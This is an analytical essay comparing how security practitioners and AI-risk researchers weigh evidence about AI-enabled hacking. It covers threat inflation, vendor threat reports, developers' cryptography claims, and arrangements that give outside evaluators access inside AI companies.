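In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources; longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's existence. To learn how the field sustains itself, the researchers examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and found that recruiting people and producing research reinforced each other.

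Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that her team began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune was going to what was already a close-knit group well placed to have influence. She said some computer science professors took the money as an ordinary grant without asking about the project behind it. Her concern is mainly about influence, and an insular community can still be right. The team's paper deliberately leaves out other communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more insular than computer security.

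Some people in AI safety share the concern that the field is insular and relies too much on theoretical arguments. Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, named both among the community's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggested that researchers who built their own intellectual community outside universities had escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

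The security community may be stronger than the AI-risk community on independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. One person coded all the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Still, security practitioners had complained about the same lack of independent checks when Anthropic published its GTG-1002 espionage report.

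### Studies of the security field

Security has its own problems with evidence. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot (2017) reviewed the philosophy of science and a decade of calls to make security research more scientific. They found that security researchers made surprisingly little use of practices that are standard in other sciences, such as stating what evidence would prove a claim wrong.

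Their central point is that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the next attack might work. Nobody can therefore refute a claim of the form "you must do X to be secure", because that would require showing that a system without X is secure. As a result, security advice accumulates, since experts can always argue for another precaution but can rarely prove that an old one is unnecessary.

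Security advice can go largely untested for decades, as password rules did. In the late 1970s, researchers recommended capital letters, digits and symbols because people kept choosing English words. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was sensible but made it hard to see what people were choosing. When researchers finally obtained data three decades later, they found that the rules were not having the predicted effect.

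Herley and van Oorschot also criticized attack demonstrations, which practitioners tend to trust most. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but people learn little from it if they already thought the target was weak. By this standard, the AI Security Institute's result in December 2026 was more informative than its result in April. Few people doubted that a capable attacker could take over the small, undefended network in the April test, but the institute itself had expected the hardened network in the December test to withstand attack for much longer.

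#### Threat inflation

In a separate literature, researchers ask whether people exaggerate cyber threats. Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, borrowed the term "threat inflation" from political science, where it means raising concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They examined the case for more federal involvement in cybersecurity, including an influential 2008 report by a Washington commission. The commission noted that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins answered that a probe is like trying a doorknob, so the number of probes isn't evidence of an attack or even of a problem.

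*Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, by Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, compared the debate over cyber threats with the months before the Iraq War, when officials made claims that the public could not verify and much of the press repeated them. It also warned of a "cyber-industrial complex" that might create demand for its own products. CITP Blog's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* replied that the paper's conclusions were wrong, although the topic deserved debate. A threat can be serious even when people have argued for it badly.

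Practitioners now say much the same about AI developers, but these earlier complaints were partly about the security industry. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) draws on 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centers. Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and dissidents, and 22 focused on such attacks. Companies wrote mostly about sophisticated attacks on victims who could afford their services.

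Maschmeyer and colleagues concluded that these threat reports serve as advertising as much as intelligence. They quote Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, then at the security company Kaspersky, who wrote in 2015 that the purpose of publishing was a "PR-coup" to attract customers and win the industry's respect. In 2026 he was among the practitioners criticizing "AI doomer arguments". People who have worked in an industry that advertises through threat reports are well placed to recognize when an AI developer does the same.

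The companies also sold fuller versions of their reports to subscribers. Anthropic therefore did what security companies had done for years when it gave its GTG-1002 indicators to selected partners and withheld them from the public. Its report was unusual because the public version contained so little.

### Where the communities differ

Herley and van Oorschot found an asymmetry in security: one failure proves that a system is dangerous, but no number of passed tests proves that it is safe. Navaie's description of AI safety relies on the same asymmetry, so the two fields share more than the idea of two cultures suggests, although they draw different rules from it.

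Security practitioners expect whoever reports a flaw to demonstrate it. Navaie argues that in AI safety the burden of proof should fall on whoever says that a system is safe, because some failures would be irreversible. The two rules conflict when a developer announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. Someone who follows Navaie's precautionary rule sees the announcement as sufficient reason for safeguards, while a security practitioner may see a company claiming that its product is dangerously powerful without showing why. Johnson reported that Ciaran Martin objected to developers' chief executives issuing dire warnings with little transparency.

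Practitioners are often less strict about evidence when they advise their own clients. A security chief asking for a bigger budget can seldom prove that an attack is coming, so he or she usually argues from what could happen. Security has a precautionary tradition too, but practitioners don't readily extend it to AI developers' claims about their own models.

The communities also weigh past harm and forecasts differently. Practitioners often prioritize fixing flaws that attackers have already used. This works well when attackers change slowly. AI-risk researchers pay more attention to trends and to what the next model might do, because records of past attacks can't include attacks that only a new model makes possible.

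Each community judges evidence in a way that fits its history. Security professionals have lived through decades of predicted catastrophes that didn't happen, beginning with the Michelangelo virus. People who follow AI have more often seen forecasts prove too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly every group had expected too little, although company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Those forecasts were mostly about what AI could do and how much it would earn, so they are little help in judging predictions of how much damage attackers would cause, which practitioners have usually doubted.

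#### How two people can agree on the facts and disagree about a warning

Suppose a developer warns that attackers will soon exploit a product, and everyone agrees the warning has a 5% chance of being right. A company that uses the product can spend $1 million on emergency work that would fully protect it. If it does nothing and the attack comes, the company will lose $10 million, and its customers and suppliers will lose another $90 million. The company's security chief counts only the company's loss, while an AI-risk researcher counts everyone's.

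| | Security chief | AI-risk researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack comes | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss from doing nothing (5% of that) | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of responding | $1 million | $1 million |
| Better choice | Do nothing | Respond |
| Lowest chance of attack that justifies responding | 10% | 1% |

The last row is the cost of responding divided by the loss. Whenever the chance of an attack is between 1% and 10%, the two will disagree about what to do, even if they accept all the same numbers and neither has made a mistake.

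If 20 such warnings arrive in a year, responding to all of them costs $20 million and prevents one attack on average. That is more than the attack would cost the company, but less than it would cost everyone combined. The security chief also has to worry that staff will stop taking warnings seriously after many false alarms.

Now suppose a $50,000 investigation could establish whether the warning is right. The company would always pay for the investigation but would pay for the emergency work only 5% of the time, so its expected cost would be $100,000. The security chief's original choice had an expected cost of $500,000 and the researcher's cost $1 million, so both should want the investigation. A security team can therefore take a developer's warning seriously and still ask for indicators or error rates, as long as the answer arrives before the attack.

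The calculation becomes less useful as the imagined loss grows. If someone values the loss at $100 trillion, even a one in 100 million chance would justify spending $1 million, and no evidence could establish or refute a probability that small. Practitioners have good reason to distrust such arguments. But AI-risk researchers often give much higher probabilities, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. The dispute is then about the evidence for the estimate. Critics of Dario Amodei's botnet warning also disputed how likely the event was, not how bad it would be.

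### Two claims about cryptography

Late in 2026, AI developers made two claims about cryptography that show how much depends on whether outsiders can check the evidence. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that in September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, one of a set of challenge numbers that cryptographers use to measure progress. RSA is a widely used encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors.

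Finding the factors of a large number is much harder than checking them. Finding that 3,233 is 53 × 61 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. RSA-896 has 270 digits, and its factors have about 135 each. A laptop can multiply them in a tiny fraction of a second, so nobody has to trust Anthropic or understand how Weis found them.

Multiplying the factors shows that someone factored the number, but not how much Claude contributed. PostQuantum.com reported that coding agents had adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. Eric Lu of Cognition had broken the previous record 16 days earlier with a different agent. A skilled programmer might have done the same with enough time, so it remains unclear whether AI provided uplift.

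Weis also said that many organizations with large fleets of these processors could now break 1024-bit keys, a size found mainly in older systems. Outsiders can also partly check this claim. The work needed to factor a large number N with the best published general method grows roughly as e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). The exponent is about 56.7 for an 896-bit number and 60.1 for a 1024-bit one, so factoring the larger number takes around e^3.4, or 30, times as much work. The formula leaves out memory and other practical requirements, but it gives critics a specific estimate to dispute.

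#### The weaknesses that the companies withheld

Outsiders could check almost nothing about the other claim. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, except for a small team working in coordination with the agency. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

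The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would delay the people working on replacements without reliably delaying attackers.

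The NSA's reported request suggests that the agency, which employs many cryptographers, took the findings seriously. This is some evidence that the weaknesses are real. But the NSA also collects foreign intelligence and can benefit from weaknesses that others don't know about, so its interest is poor evidence that keeping them secret serves the public.

Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready works less well in cryptography, because replacing an algorithm used in millions of products can take years. The history of SHA-1, a method for computing file hashes, supports publishing early. Cryptographers published a serious weakness in it in 2005, and researchers first produced two different files with the same hash in 2017, so companies had 12 years to move to a better algorithm. AI might make the time between a published weakness and a working attack much shorter, which would strengthen the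 case for starting replacements early but also make it riskier to publish the details.

For some weaknesses, the companies could prove their claim without revealing the method. If they can forge digital signatures, for example, an outside cryptographer could create a new key and ask them to forge a signature with it. The test would still reveal which algorithm was weak, and it works only for attacks that can actually be carried out. An attack that reduced the work of breaking a cipher from 2^128 steps to 2^100 would be a major discovery, but it would take about 40,000 years to run at a billion billion steps per second, so someone would have to read the mathematics to confirm it.

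Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for cases like this and a procedure for deciding when information is too dangerous to publish. Trusted outside cryptographers could examine the findings and publish only their conclusion. The public would still have to trust someone, but no longer only the companies and an intelligence agency.

### Whether the critics apply the same standard to others

One case from 2025 suggests that at least some practitioners also demand evidence from people outside the AI industry, and that their skepticism of AI developers is more than hostility to a rival industry. A working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security attributed about 80% of more than 2,800 ransomware incidents to groups that used AI. Shortly before Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report, Kevin Beaumont criticized the paper harshly for labeling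 almost every major ransomware gang as an AI user without evidence. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, also ridiculed it. In November, The Register reported that MIT had withdrawn the paper.

Beaumont later criticized Anthropic for much the same reason, holding it to the standard he had already applied to a famous university and a company in his own industry.

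But this was an easy test for a skeptic, because he thought both claims exaggerated AI's role. A harder test is to scrutinize a claim that supports one's own side. Bruce Schneier did worse on that test when he cited AISLE's results without mentioning how much help the small models had received. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who is on the other side, publicly withdrew his own exaggerated claim about Mythos. Consistency in judging evidence seems to depend more on the person than on the community.

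### Simpler explanations

Security practitioners disagree among themselves, as do AI-risk researchers, which suggests that different cultures are not the main cause of the dispute. Thomas Ptacek told his fellow practitioners not to bet against language models, while many commenters on Hacker News dismissed Anthropic's claims as advertising. The GTG-1002 report alarmed Rob T. Lee, but Beaumont found it useless. Among AI-risk researchers, Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, urged Anthropic in April 2026 to release Mythos with strict refusals because he thought keeping a powerful model for internal use was riskier. Many others in his field thought withholding it was plainly right.

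Commercial interest explains some of this disagreement better, since companies on every side tend to reach conclusions that favor their own products. But it doesn't explain everyone's position. Daniel Stenberg had no rival model to sell when he called the Mythos launch a marketing stunt, and he recommended AI tools from several companies in the same post. Commercial interest also doesn't easily explain Hubinger's warning about his own employer.

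Unequal access to models and logs may explain more of the disagreement than either. If so, disagreement about the facts should shrink when outsiders can see the evidence, and it often has. After Sean Heelan published his code, people argued mostly about what his results meant. Schneier was more impressed by Mythos when the evidence came from Mozilla than when it came from Anthropic. Stenberg is a partial exception, since he remained unimpressed after seeing the results of one Mythos scan of curl.

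More access to evidence would not resolve every dispute. More logs would not have ended the disagreement between Jacob Klein of Anthropic and Bob Rudis of GreyNoise over how much it mattered that AI saved attackers labor. They also could not confirm or refute Amodei's warning, which is about models that don't exist yet. The cultural explanation is most convincing for disputes like these, where the evidence is insufficient and people rely on what their field has taught them to worry about.

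#### People who belong to both communities

Some people have worked in both fields, which weakens the cultural explanation. Jason Clinton, a security professional, failed to meet his own field's standard of proof when he made the mistaken claim about Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Nicholas Carlini, an experienced security researcher, helped write Anthropic's technical account of Mythos. The penetration tester who reviewed the Mythos dispute for the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with the AI-risk community, concluded that the model was probably much better than its rivals at finding vulnerabilities, but that its advantage in general hacking was probably small.

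These examples don't show that training in security leads people to one conclusion about AI. Practitioners who already believe that models are dangerous are more likely to join a developer, where they then see private evidence and earn a salary. To separate these effects, a study would have to compare people's views before and after they joined.

#### What surveys show

No published survey or forecasting study appears to have asked security practitioners and AI-risk researchers the same questions about AI and hacking. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) made a related comparison between its employees and US adults. The groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of responding employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. This fits the idea that people disagree more about forecasts than about present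 abilities, but it is weak evidence about practitioners, who know much more about hacking than the public does.

In a useful survey, both groups would predict countable events, such as the number of zero-days attackers exploit in a year. They would also rate how bad a false alarm and a missed attack would be. Their answers would show whether the groups make different predictions or make the same predictions but weigh them differently.

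### Bringing outside evaluators into the companies

Developers have begun to give some outsiders the access that critics lacked. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had studied the Hugging Face attack, access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compared the six to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

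An early report showed the limits of this approach. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. Readers could rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's, but they couldn't check the redacted evidence themselves.

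These evaluators also come mainly from AI research, and none of the four organizations is a security company. A practitioner who distrusts the AI-risk community may not find METR much more persuasive than Anthropic. An incident-response firm that examined a developer's logs after the next espionage case might convince more practitioners, particularly if it could also talk to the victims.

The two fields have worked together most closely on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped create. When OpenAI's models beat it, the centre accepted the result and questioned only how much it showed about real organizations.
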